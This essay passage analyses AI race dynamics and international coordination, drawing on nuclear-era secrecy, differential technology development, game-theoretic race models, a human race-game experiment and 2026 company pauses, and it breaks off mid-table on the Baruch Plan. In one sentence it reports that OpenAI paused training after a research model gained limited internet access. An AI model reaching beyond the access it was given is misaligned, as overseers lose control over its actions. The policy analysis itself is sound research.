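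Verified software for power companies does well on most of these points. Nobody can remove the protection without breaking into a company's systems, and a careless developer gains only one more set of training exercises to add to the free ones already available.

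## Can the dangerous parts be kept secret or left until last?

A programme can try to keep secret any results that would help careless developers. It can also work on defences first, so that they are ready before anything dangerous gets out. Nuclear physicists tried secrecy in 1939, before any government asked them to.

### How physicists tried to hide the chain reaction

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised how a nuclear chain reaction might work. If a particle that hits a nucleus makes it release two more, each of those can hit another nucleus. By 1935 he was proposing that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. According to Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), leading British physicists found the idea of scientific secrecy alien and thought the chain reaction unworkable, which was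 true of the version Szilard then had in mind.

In January 1939 news reached New York that neutrons could split uranium. Szilard, who had moved there, asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep work on fission secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant preparing for it.

In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose Paris group was the only one besides Columbia's doing the crucial experiment. He warned that bombs might be possible and said a cable about withholding results might follow. Fermi wrote to Paris two days later and didn't mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published their finding that uranium releases neutrons when it splits.

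The Columbia physicists found the same thing at about the time German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still opposed secrecy but agreed to follow the majority, and asked the *Physical Review* to hold back their papers. Szilard's friends then cabled Paris with a plan. Laboratories would keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to hold back its results, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined in. The French were the main group that had not yet agreed.

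Joliot-Curie called the plan "very reasonable" but too late, and soon cabled that he would publish. He disliked secrecy on principle, and his group thought a bomb was many years away. They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If someone broke it, the French could lose the credit for their discoveries and the money they needed to develop nuclear power. An American press release had wrongly reported that the Washington group made the French discovery first, so it no longer seemed to be secret. Later that month, Joliot-Curie wrote to Szilard that he accepted an agreement in principle, but that it would have to cover every laboratory able to do the work.

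The next French paper, in April, estimated that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. If each fission releases ν neutrons, a chain reaction can continue only if more than 1/ν of them split another nucleus. Columbia's estimate of about two meant that over half had to do so, whereas a figure of 3.5 would require only 29 per cent. The true figure is about 2.5, which requires 40 per cent, so the French paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was. It convinced many physicists, prompted official research in Britain and Germany, and may have done the same in the Soviet Union.

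### What the silence achieved

French, German and British scientists stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939. American scientists kept publishing, because their government left the decision to them. Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor and kept asking others to withhold theirs. In the spring of 1940 Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, and he lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result. A senior colleague, George Pegram, eventually persuaded Fermi to keep it secret.

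That June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send his committee any paper related to fission before printing it. The committee would show sensitive papers only to a few researchers. Breit expected to publish them eventually with their original dates, so the authors would still get credit. By then German troops were chasing the remains of the French army, and the editors agreed. Within weeks the committee controlled everything that American journals printed on fission.

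Fermi's carbon figure is the best evidence that this mattered. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and graphite, a form of carbon, is much easier to obtain than the alternative, heavy water. German physicists measured carbon's absorption themselves and got a figure more than twice Fermi's, probably because their graphite was impure. They turned to heavy water and never had enough of it. French physicists who had escaped to Britain made a similar mistake, but the British could eventually check it against Fermi's result. Weart thinks publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

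The effect on a German bomb is less certain. Historians later pointed out that another German physicist noticed the impurities, and that army officials expected purer graphite to cost more than heavy water from occupied Norway. According to *Are you really in a race?*, Germany decided against a full bomb programme in 1942 because it would take three or four years and use materials and workers needed elsewhere. A graphite reactor would have helped with only some of these problems. The silence also had a drawback, because it convinced the Soviet physicist Flerov that the Americans were working on a bomb.

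### More partners, more leaks

Breit's committee dealt with a small group of physicists who mostly feared the same enemy. An international safety programme would include competitors and need outsiders to check its work. Gabin Kolly, who co-wrote the explainer of Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture, told a commenter that the plan's formal models probably shouldn't be public, but that protecting them from theft would make it harder to coordinate internationally and invite many researchers to help.

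Suppose each reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a serious flaw in the design and a 2 per cent chance of leaking it. If they act independently, the chances are:

| Reviewers | Nobody notices the flaw | Somebody leaks the design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 2% |
| 5 | 17% | 10% |
| 10 | 3% | 18% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 33% |

The first few reviewers are well worth the risk. Going from ten reviewers to twenty barely lowers the chance of missing the flaw but nearly doubles the chance of a leak. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever reviewers tend to find the same flaws and each can leak separately. A programme that admits members for political reasons may have to admit many more than it needs for checking.

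Kolly suggested that publishing the model might be acceptable if no other group could afford to train an AI system in it. But if training costs keep falling as they have, that protection would last only a few years.

### What a developer can safely reveal

A programme can publish some of its work and keep the rest secret. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) considers separately what happens when developers reveal their methods, safety techniques and plans.

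Sharing algorithms and code brings competitors closer together, because they then differ mainly in computing power and data. Bostrom gives the example of a safety measure that takes six months to design and test after the rest of the AI is working. A developer with a one-year lead can add it and still be ahead, but one with a three-month lead has to skip it or be overtaken. A close race also makes it harder to use any safety measure that slows the AI down.

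However, Bostrom thinks safety work may benefit more from outside help than other AI research does. Developers find it easier to fool themselves about whether their AI is safe than about what it can do, because they get less feedback on safety. He therefore calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. This is a significant condition, because safety methods have often turned out to be useful for building better AI.

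He also favours openness about a project's goals and governance. Competitors who expect to share in a project's success have less reason to rush. Openness about what its AI can do helps governments prepare, but may encourage others to race.

Bostrom suggests that a project could publish freely at first and stop when its work becomes dangerous, since early results will probably have spread by then. But if it can stop publishing whenever it likes, its early openness doesn't reliably commit it to sharing the benefits later. Leading AI companies have become more secretive since 2017, though they also had commercial reasons.

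### Developing the protective parts first

When secrecy is unlikely to last, the order in which technologies arrive matters more. In 2002, Bostrom proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. He called this differential technological development. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues describe three ways to do it: delay the risky technology, advance protective technologies, and advance safer substitutes. They published a revised version in 2024 as *Risk-sensitive innovation*.

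Anders Sandberg writes in *Differential Technology Development* that bans and delays tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, few people want it and a single authority can enforce the rules. Training the largest AI models needs large facilities, but many people want the results and no single authority is in charge.

Preparations for quantum computers are an example of advancing protection. A powerful enough quantum computer could break nearly all current encryption, so organisations are working to install new methods before anyone has such a computer. Solar power is a safer substitute for fossil fuels. Its panels have become about 20 per cent cheaper each time the total number shipped doubled, so ten doublings reduce the price to about 11 per cent of what it was (0.8<sup>10</sup>). Governments and customers who buy early therefore help make solar power cheap sooner.

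Advancing protection also avoids the unilateralist's curse, the problem that delaying a risky technology requires every developer to hold back. One funder who sees the value of a protective project can pay for it without anyone else's agreement, which is true of few other parts of a safety programme.

However, a protective technology helps only if people use it and it is strong enough. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with locks that required a code. Sandberg notes that military resentment slowed their introduction, and that officers may have set some of the codes to all zeros. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defences alone, because they would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction.

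### MacAskill's proposal for AI

In January 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill applied the idea to AI in Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*. Many proposals for an international AI project would give it control of all training runs that use more than a certain amount of computing. MacAskill would restrict only those runs that aim to build AI that can automate AI research or chip design, or produce things like engineered pathogens. He worries most about automating AI research, because AI that could do all of it might improve too fast for people to respond.

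Companies could still train other powerful models. Governments would offer grants, prizes and purchase commitments to encourage AI for forecasting, policy advice, moral reasoning, education and negotiation. Some of these abilities would be safe to share with rivals. For example, if the United States and a rival each had AI that was good at finding mutually beneficial agreements, both could gain.

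MacAskill thinks companies would accept this more readily than a complete ban, and countries outside the project would have less reason to race if they could use many of its results. Enforcement might also be practical, because only a few companies can afford such large training runs. Inspectors could test models at intervals during training or work inside the companies.

MacAskill calls the note a work in progress and names two problems. The rules might not cover every dangerous ability, and other people might modify permitted models into prohibited ones.

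### Can anyone draw the line?

A reader of MacAskill's proposal asked how the rules would define AI that can "meaningfully" automate AI research. MacAskill had argued that a precise definition isn't essential, since fraud is illegal even though no law lists every form of it. But courts usually judge fraud after it has happened, whereas these rules would have to stop a model before it sped up research. Current AI may also meet the definition already, since METR attributes most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to help from AI. Enforcing the rules now could mean removing skills that companies already sell to programmers.

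The encouraged abilities also overlap with the restricted ones. An AI system that is good at forecasting may be good at predicting which AI experiments will succeed, and choosing experiments is a large part of research.

Modifying existing models makes this harder. Suppose the rules apply to training runs of 100 units of computing or more, and a company legally trains a general model with 120. Somebody else then uses 2 units to teach it to do AI research. If the rules treat each run separately, the second is far below the limit. Regulators could count all the computing that went into a model, but that won't help once anyone can download its parameters and continue the training privately. The developer would have to keep the parameters secret, so MacAskill's approach still depends partly on secrecy. In a companion note, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he argues that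 a temporary monopoly would make the parameters easier to secure.

Experts have sometimes failed to recognise dangerous results even when looking for them. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to stop him publishing, and American engineers translated his book and used it in designing the stealth bomber. In June 1940, while Szilard was trying to keep the route to plutonium secret, two physicists in California published its first and most essential step without noticing the connection with fission.

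Opinions about which technologies are protective also change. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) points out that Bostrom's 2002 paper recommended getting superintelligence early, because it could help with other dangers such as nanotechnology. Few people would now call that differential development. Nielsen also discusses missile shields, which seem defensive but may make a country more willing to strike first.

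Sandberg agrees that such judgements are often unreliable but thinks some are easy. Physicists could tell that a nuclear bomb would be far more destructive than an ordinary one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. He expects the method to work best for protective tools that act directly on a known problem, and worst for general-purpose technologies. By that test, new encryption is a much better candidate than a general method for making AI more reliable.

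### What rivals infer from silence

Secrecy can also make rivals more suspicious. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a foreign laboratory has made a breakthrough. Laboratories always stop publishing after a breakthrough, and 20 per cent of the others stop for ordinary reasons. If this one stops, the government should raise its estimate to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 36 per cent

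If laboratories never published, outsiders would learn nothing from their silence and the estimate would stay at 10 per cent. A programme that starts open and later closes, as Bostrom suggests, therefore risks revealing when its work becomes important.

A project that publishes its intentions may still not reassure anyone. In the 1970s the Soviet Union expected the United States to cheat on the new treaty banning biological weapons. Partly for that reason, the Soviet Union broke the treaty and built the largest biological weapons programme in history, as *Are you really in a race?* recounts. The United States had ended its own programme, as President Nixon announced in 1969, but the treaty provided no inspections that could have shown this to Soviet leaders.

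### One programme in two orders

Suppose a programme builds two components, one at a time. One is an AI research assistant, which takes a year to build and doubles the speed of any AI research. The other is a set of safety tools, which takes five years to build without the assistant and another year for everyone to adopt. A careless developer is seven years from building dangerous AI unless they get the assistant.

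If the project releases the assistant first, it finishes the safety tools in another two and a half years instead of five. But the careless developer, which has six years of work left at that point, can then finish in three.

| Plan | Everyone uses the safety tools by | Careless developer is ready by | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the assistant first | Year 4.5 | Year 4 | No |
| Build and release the safety tools first | Year 6 | Year 7 | Yes |
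| Build the assistant first but keep it secret | Year 4.5 | Year 7 | Yes |

Working on the safety tools first takes a year and a half longer, but the plan then succeeds instead of failing. The secret assistant looks better still, with two and a half years to spare, but the plan fails if the assistant leaks before the end of year 2. As more members use it to speed up their work, more people could leak it.

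Releasing the safety tools first requires no secrecy, but it does depend on nobody else releasing a similar assistant, which the programme can't control. If an ordinary AI company releases one at the end of year 2, both the programme and the careless developer can use it to finish sooner. Both then finish at year 4.5, leaving the programme no time to spare. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about AI that finds software flaws, where much depends on whether defenders can deploy it before harmful uses spread.

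## Why do developers who fear the technology still race?

Finishing the safety tools first only helps if no ordinary AI company releases something dangerous in the meantime, and some of the people who run these companies say they fear that. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly and warned that commercial competition can make the risks worse. He said he builds AI anyway because, if careful developers stayed out, people would lose benefits such as cures for diseases, or authoritarian governments would get the technology instead.

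In most game-theoretic models of this situation, developers race even though they understand the danger and would all be better off going slower.

### A race that nobody wants to end in disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, between 0 and a maximum of μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losing teams took.

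A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the teams' "enmity", or how much they mind losing. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. It would then get almost s − Δ, which is its own chance of avoiding disaster. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The follower therefore overtakes if

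s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > Δ/e

So the leader can adopt a safety level of at most Δ/e. If its lead Δ is at least e, it can take every precaution and still win.

For example, let the leader's capability be 0.8, the follower's 0.5 and e 0.6. The lead is 0.3, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, which leaves a 50 per cent chance of disaster. The table shows why the leader doesn't choose a higher safety level.

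| Leader's safety | Follower's payoff if it overtakes | Follower's payoff if it stays behind | What the follower does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.16 | Stays behind |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Has no reason to overtake |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.24 | Overtakes |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | Overtakes |

If both teams took full precautions, the leader would still win and there would be no disaster. The leader's payoff would rise from 0.5 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.4. But the follower could then do even better by lowering its safety to just under 0.7 and winning. The leader expects this and halves its own safety to prevent it.

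Telling these teams that AI is dangerous would change nothing, because they already consider disaster the worst possible result. Lowering e would help. At e = 0.3 the leader could take full precautions, whereas with the original e and a lead of only 0.1, the chance of disaster would be 83 per cent.

One way to reduce e is to make winning less valuable. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise that the winner will give part of its gains to good causes. Suppose the winner gives away half, and the teams think money going to those causes is only 20 per cent as bad as a disaster. The effective value of e then falls from 0.6 to 0.33, and the leader's safety rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The two teams' payoffs rise from 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.81 and 0.54. The promise would take effect only if every competitor signed, so that no team would be bound alone. Making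 sure the winner pays is harder, since a company with such powerful AI might be able to ignore the courts.

### Why more information can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result is that teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities. Suppose they know nothing, not even how capable they are themselves. Each of n teams then has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s. The cost is an extra chance x of disaster, but only if the team wins, so on average it is x/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

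s = μ/(en)

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.6, this gives a safety level of 0.83. The formulas in the paper give these average chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 0.6 | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A team that doesn't know where it or its rivals stand can expect that a small cut in safety usually won't change who wins. A team that knows it is just behind can see that a small cut in safety would win it the race, so the leader has to respond. A team that knows only that it is weak also takes more risks, because it will probably lose otherwise.

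The rows differ because knowing a rival's capability can also be reassuring. A leader that discovers it is far ahead can be careful. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners, and risk is lower in every column. Adding teams usually raises the risk. In the top row, the chance of disaster is 72 per cent with five teams that know everything, compared with 48 per cent with two.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements, so their result doesn't mean that AI companies should hide their progress. The teams in their model also choose a safety level once and can't respond to each other, whereas real companies can change course every month.

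### When two firms can slow down together

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can continuously adjust their speed, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed. There is no risk while safety work can handle the leading firm's AI. Once the AI's capabilities exceed that level, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk may increase as the AI gets further ahead of safety.

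If the firms' capabilities are A and B, the first one's profit is proportional to e<sup>αA − βB</sup>, so it gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's. (Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity.) The firms can race, which means going at full speed forever, or pace, which means advancing only as fast as safety does. Which of these can last depends on how the hazard, the rate at which disasters occur, compares with two cutoffs:

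(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

In an invented example, α = 0.4, β = 0.3 and g = 0.5, time is measured in years, and the hazard is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. If both firms race, their profits grow by about 10 per cent a year. If only one races, its profits grow by 49 per cent a year and the other's shrink by 26 per cent. The cutoffs are 0.05 and 0.2.

| Chance of disaster per year if firms race | What can last |
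|---|---|
| Under 5% | Only racing |
| 5% to 18% | Racing or pacing |
| Over 18% | Pacing, but not racing |

Slowing down together reduces each firm's growth by about five percentage points a year, so neither will do it unless racing is at least that dangerous. If the danger is above a second, higher cutoff, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

In the middle range, both firms would rather pace than race, but they can still get stuck racing. A firm that slows down alone gets a short period of safety, loses its lead, and then faces the same danger as before, so each firm needs to know that its rival will slow down too. Barrett thought reassurance could solve this kind of problem without enforcement.

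Faster safety research also helps. If safety advanced at 90 per cent of top speed instead of half, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 0.01 and 0.04, because the firms would give up much less growth by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the cost of a disaster. A developer who also cared about everyone else would be willing to slow down at lower levels of risk.

Pacing is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress. Fudenberg and Koh assume that rivals see a model only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly speeds up has the whole lag to build a lead before its rival can react. If the lag is a year and g is 0.5, that lead equals six months of research at full speed.

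With the same invented numbers, and firms that discount future profits at 20 per cent a year, their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can still hold:

| Chance of disaster per year if firms race | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 6% | 5 months |
| 10% | 2.4 years |
| 14% | 5.9 years |

At 6 per cent, pacing is only slightly better than racing, so even a small hidden lead is tempting. Above the higher cutoff, pacing can hold no matter how long the lag is. Outside evaluators who work inside a company, as METR did at Anthropic, could shorten the lag by reporting progress before deployment.

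More information therefore helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas it usually hurts in Armstrong and colleagues' older model. The results differ because only Fudenberg and Koh's model gives rivals time to respond. Companies release AI models every few months, so that model seems closer to the present situation. The older model may better describe the end of a race, when the leader could win before anyone else reacts.

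### How large each incentive is

Fudenberg and Koh don't try to estimate how strong these pressures are for real companies. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, attempts this for three companies during the period when AI goes from automating programming to outperforming human scientists in every field. Gan asks how much another month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a company would accept it. If there are N companies, the answer is

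Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an early arrival improves a company's chance of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With N = 3, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the total is about 8.3 per cent a month:

| Why a company resists delay | Size per month |
|---|---|
| Later profits are worth less | 0.25% |
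| It bears only a third of the danger it adds | 0.5% |
| Arriving later makes it less likely to win the market | 7.5% |

If one rule bound all three companies, only the 0.25 per cent would remain, because a delay that affects everyone doesn't change who wins. Gan's scenario then turns out very differently:

| Case | Computing used to improve AI | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 75% |
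| Race, but each company counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| Race, but speed doesn't help to win the market | 0.33% | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 6% |

These figures illustrate the incentives but do not measure them. The 75 per cent is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan also chose κ to make the companies spend half their computing on research, so the 7.5 per cent is just the remainder that the other two reasons do not explain.

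The table also doesn't show how much of the danger comes from competition for the market. Removing that competition first closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the companies already count all the danger they add, removing it closes only 39 per cent. The average of the two is 65 per cent, which falls to 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25 per cent instead of 75. Commercial competition is important in every case, but it isn't always the main cause.

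A company that slows down alone achieves only about a quarter of the reduction in catastrophic risk that a common rule would. If one company slows to the speed the rule would set, the other two cut the share of their computing used for research only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent.

Requiring more safety work has a similar weakness. If each company has to use 25 per cent of its computing for safety instead of 5 per cent, it puts all the rest into research, and the chance of catastrophe is still 54 per cent. If the companies also kept to a common speed, the chance would be 4 per cent. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but it sets no speed limit, so Gan expects the race to stay as fast as before.

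Gan finds that complete openness would work as well as a common rule. If every company published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, so nobody would have a reason to hurry. Bostrom worried about openness because competitors who are close together can't take precautions without falling behind, but Gan assumes that companies always stay exactly level, even if one skips precautions. Real companies publish late and keep some of their work private. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the published findings without sharing their own.

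### What people did in a race game

All of these models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, watched real people play a race game online. They analysed the choices of 338 participants, who played in pairs as competing companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps. They also earned a payment each round:

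| Player's choice | Payment if the rival chose Safe | Payment if the rival chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so a game lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100, and players who tied split the prize. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

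Players in this game are tempted to cut corners just once. Two players who choose Safe for nine rounds get 59 each. If one of them chooses Unsafe in a single round, that player wins the whole prize. Even in the 90 per cent group, the risk of losing everything is then only 10 per cent, so the player can expect about 99. If both players in that group always choose Unsafe, each can expect only about 7.

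Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but they found no significant difference. Players' general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either. When the researchers looked for other patterns, the clearest was that players copied their rivals. Among players who had chosen Safe in the previous round and were level with their rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

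Players who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often, which is the finding in the paper's title, but the evidence for this is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by roughly a third. The effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was small and in the opposite direction. The researchers tested these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment should check them.

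The game also lacks some important features of an AI race. A setback hurts only the winner, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Two players who always choose Unsafe earn more per round than two who always choose Safe, so a race doesn't hurt them until the end. The experiment had no comparison group of players without a rival, so it can't show how much competition increased unsafe behaviour.

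In August, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on the same game and on versions with up to five players, and found no common strategy. Models that chose Unsafe about equally often could react quite differently to a rival's choices or to being behind. Some could repeat the rules correctly but lost track of the score or miscalculated the payoffs. Rewording the description of the game could also change how they played. Using language models as stand-ins for company leaders would therefore be unwise.

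Neither experiment let players negotiate, sign an agreement or inspect each other's work, so the results are evidence about how a race develops without these options. They provide little evidence about whether agreements would work.

### How many people would have to agree?

In *An easy coordination problem?* (April 2026), Katja Grace doubts that coordination is as hard as people assume. She points out that four of the people in the race already say that AI is a huge risk: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. She expects that if the four decided together to pause, they could win over the others they needed and work out how to check on each other. She accepts that China's leader would also have to agree, but asks what would stop him, since dangerous AI threatens his country too.

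She argues through a series of questions and doesn't explain how the checking would work. More than five people would also have to agree if other companies could take the lead while these four waited, and that number grows as the technology spreads. But she makes a good point about the middle range in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If racing and pacing are both stable and everyone prefers pacing, a few powerful people might be able to switch from racing to pacing by agreeing to.

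Events have since partly tested her idea. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Hassabis and Musk voiced support for pacing soon after Amodei's essay in September. However, the four companies have not paused together.

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, David Karpf (2026) suspects that the companies don't want to slow down as much as they say. He agrees with Amodei about commercial competition, but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public offering. Karpf therefore thinks outside monitoring needs the threat of serious government penalties behind it. Karnofsky similarly thinks too many AI developers want to race.

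It is hard to tell a company that races reluctantly from one that races willingly, because both press ahead while their rivals do. They would behave differently only if their rivals credibly stopped, in which case the reluctant company would stop too and the willing one would take the lead. Until then, a company's statements about what it would do are weak evidence of which kind it is.

### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

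Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether racing is in anyone's interest, even the winner's. They start from the usual view that racing is a prisoners' dilemma, using these payoffs for two countries:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get a payoff of 2 instead of the 3 they would get if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that these payoffs overstate the benefit of winning. A country that hurries is more likely to lose control of its own AI, and a rival that expects to be dominated might attack before the race is over. Even the winner may not be able to dominate the others. Racing also makes the rival more likely to race.

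Suppose they are right, and racing against a rival that holds back is worth 2.5 instead of 4. Holding back is then the best response to a rival that holds back, but racing is still the best response to a rival that races. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is better when

3p > 2.5p + 2(1 − p)

which means that p must be above 80 per cent. Even in this version, a country that is only 70 per cent sure of its rival should race. These numbers are invented, and a lower value for mutual racing would reduce the confidence required. But they show that racing can be a mistake for both countries together without being a mistake for either one alone.

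Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible. They think countries can influence each other through cooperation and careful deterrence. If so, the main obstacle is mistrust, which is easier to overcome than a real conflict of interest.

### What the 2026 pauses cost the race

Two leading companies did hold back in 2026, at different times. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It later explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it paused after a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

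Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was delaying its next model. According to StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, it put off pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company mainly wanted time to make the model's parameters harder to steal and to improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. OpenAI echoed his call for guardrails, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

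Taken literally, Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't fit these events. It predicts that when two teams are level and know it, the winner's safety level is zero. Anthropic and OpenAI were tied on Epoch AI's general index in October, yet both gave up time for safety that autumn. One likely reason is that neither knows exactly what the other has built but not released. The model also leaves out the commercial value of safety, since a company can lose customers after an accident or lose its lead if someone steals its AI system.

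Fudenberg and Koh's model fits OpenAI's halt somewhat better, because a firm that thinks the risk has suddenly risen may slow down without waiting for its rival. Anthropic's motive is less clear. It may have been responding to higher risk or trying to encourage others to slow down. In either case, a short pause is weak evidence that a company would accept a long one.

The pauses were also very short compared with the time a safety programme needs. The AI Futures Project estimated how long Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities if the rest of its research continued. The median estimate was two to three days, which the project thinks is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). At that rate, a company has to postpone a training run by about 17 days to delay those capabilities by one day.

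Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic may lose customers if it releases a model six weeks late, even though its researchers kept finding better methods in the meantime.

Slowing the research itself would do more. Anthropic has also promised to try waiting 14 days before it uses each new model to develop the next one. The AI Futures Project estimates the effects of such waiting periods as follows, if companies kept to them throughout the period of rapid progress:

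| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI automates nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Amodei recommends the longer period for all frontier companies. The estimates are very uncertain, and those for the longer period are based on a rule that starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. This shift could matter more than the six weeks, because faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain.

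Even the longer waiting period would be too short for the programme in the earlier worked example, which finished two years late. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he says little about international agreements. Lifland replies that making them that small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China.

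## Would an international agreement or a single joint project buy enough time?

If a slowdown has to last longer than the American lead over China, China has to slow down as well. Governments could agree to slow down and check each other's compliance. They could also move the most dangerous work into one joint project, which would leave fewer developers to race. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed doing both for atomic energy.

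### The Baruch Plan

The proposal grew out of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which a committee that included Robert Oppenheimer wrote for the State Department in March 1946. The committee didn't believe inspectors alone could stop countries from making bombs. A reactor built for electricity also produces plutonium, so inspectors would have to follow every national programme closely and guess what its managers intended. The committee wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. Countries would keep only work that couldn't lead to a bomb, such as medical research. Inspection would then be simpler, because any uranium plant outside the authority's control would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for.

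Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman chose to represent the United States, presented a revised version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He kept the authority but added punishments for violations, and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the opposite order:

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
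|---|---|---|
| First | Set up the authority, with inspections and punishments | Sign a treaty banning atomic bombs |
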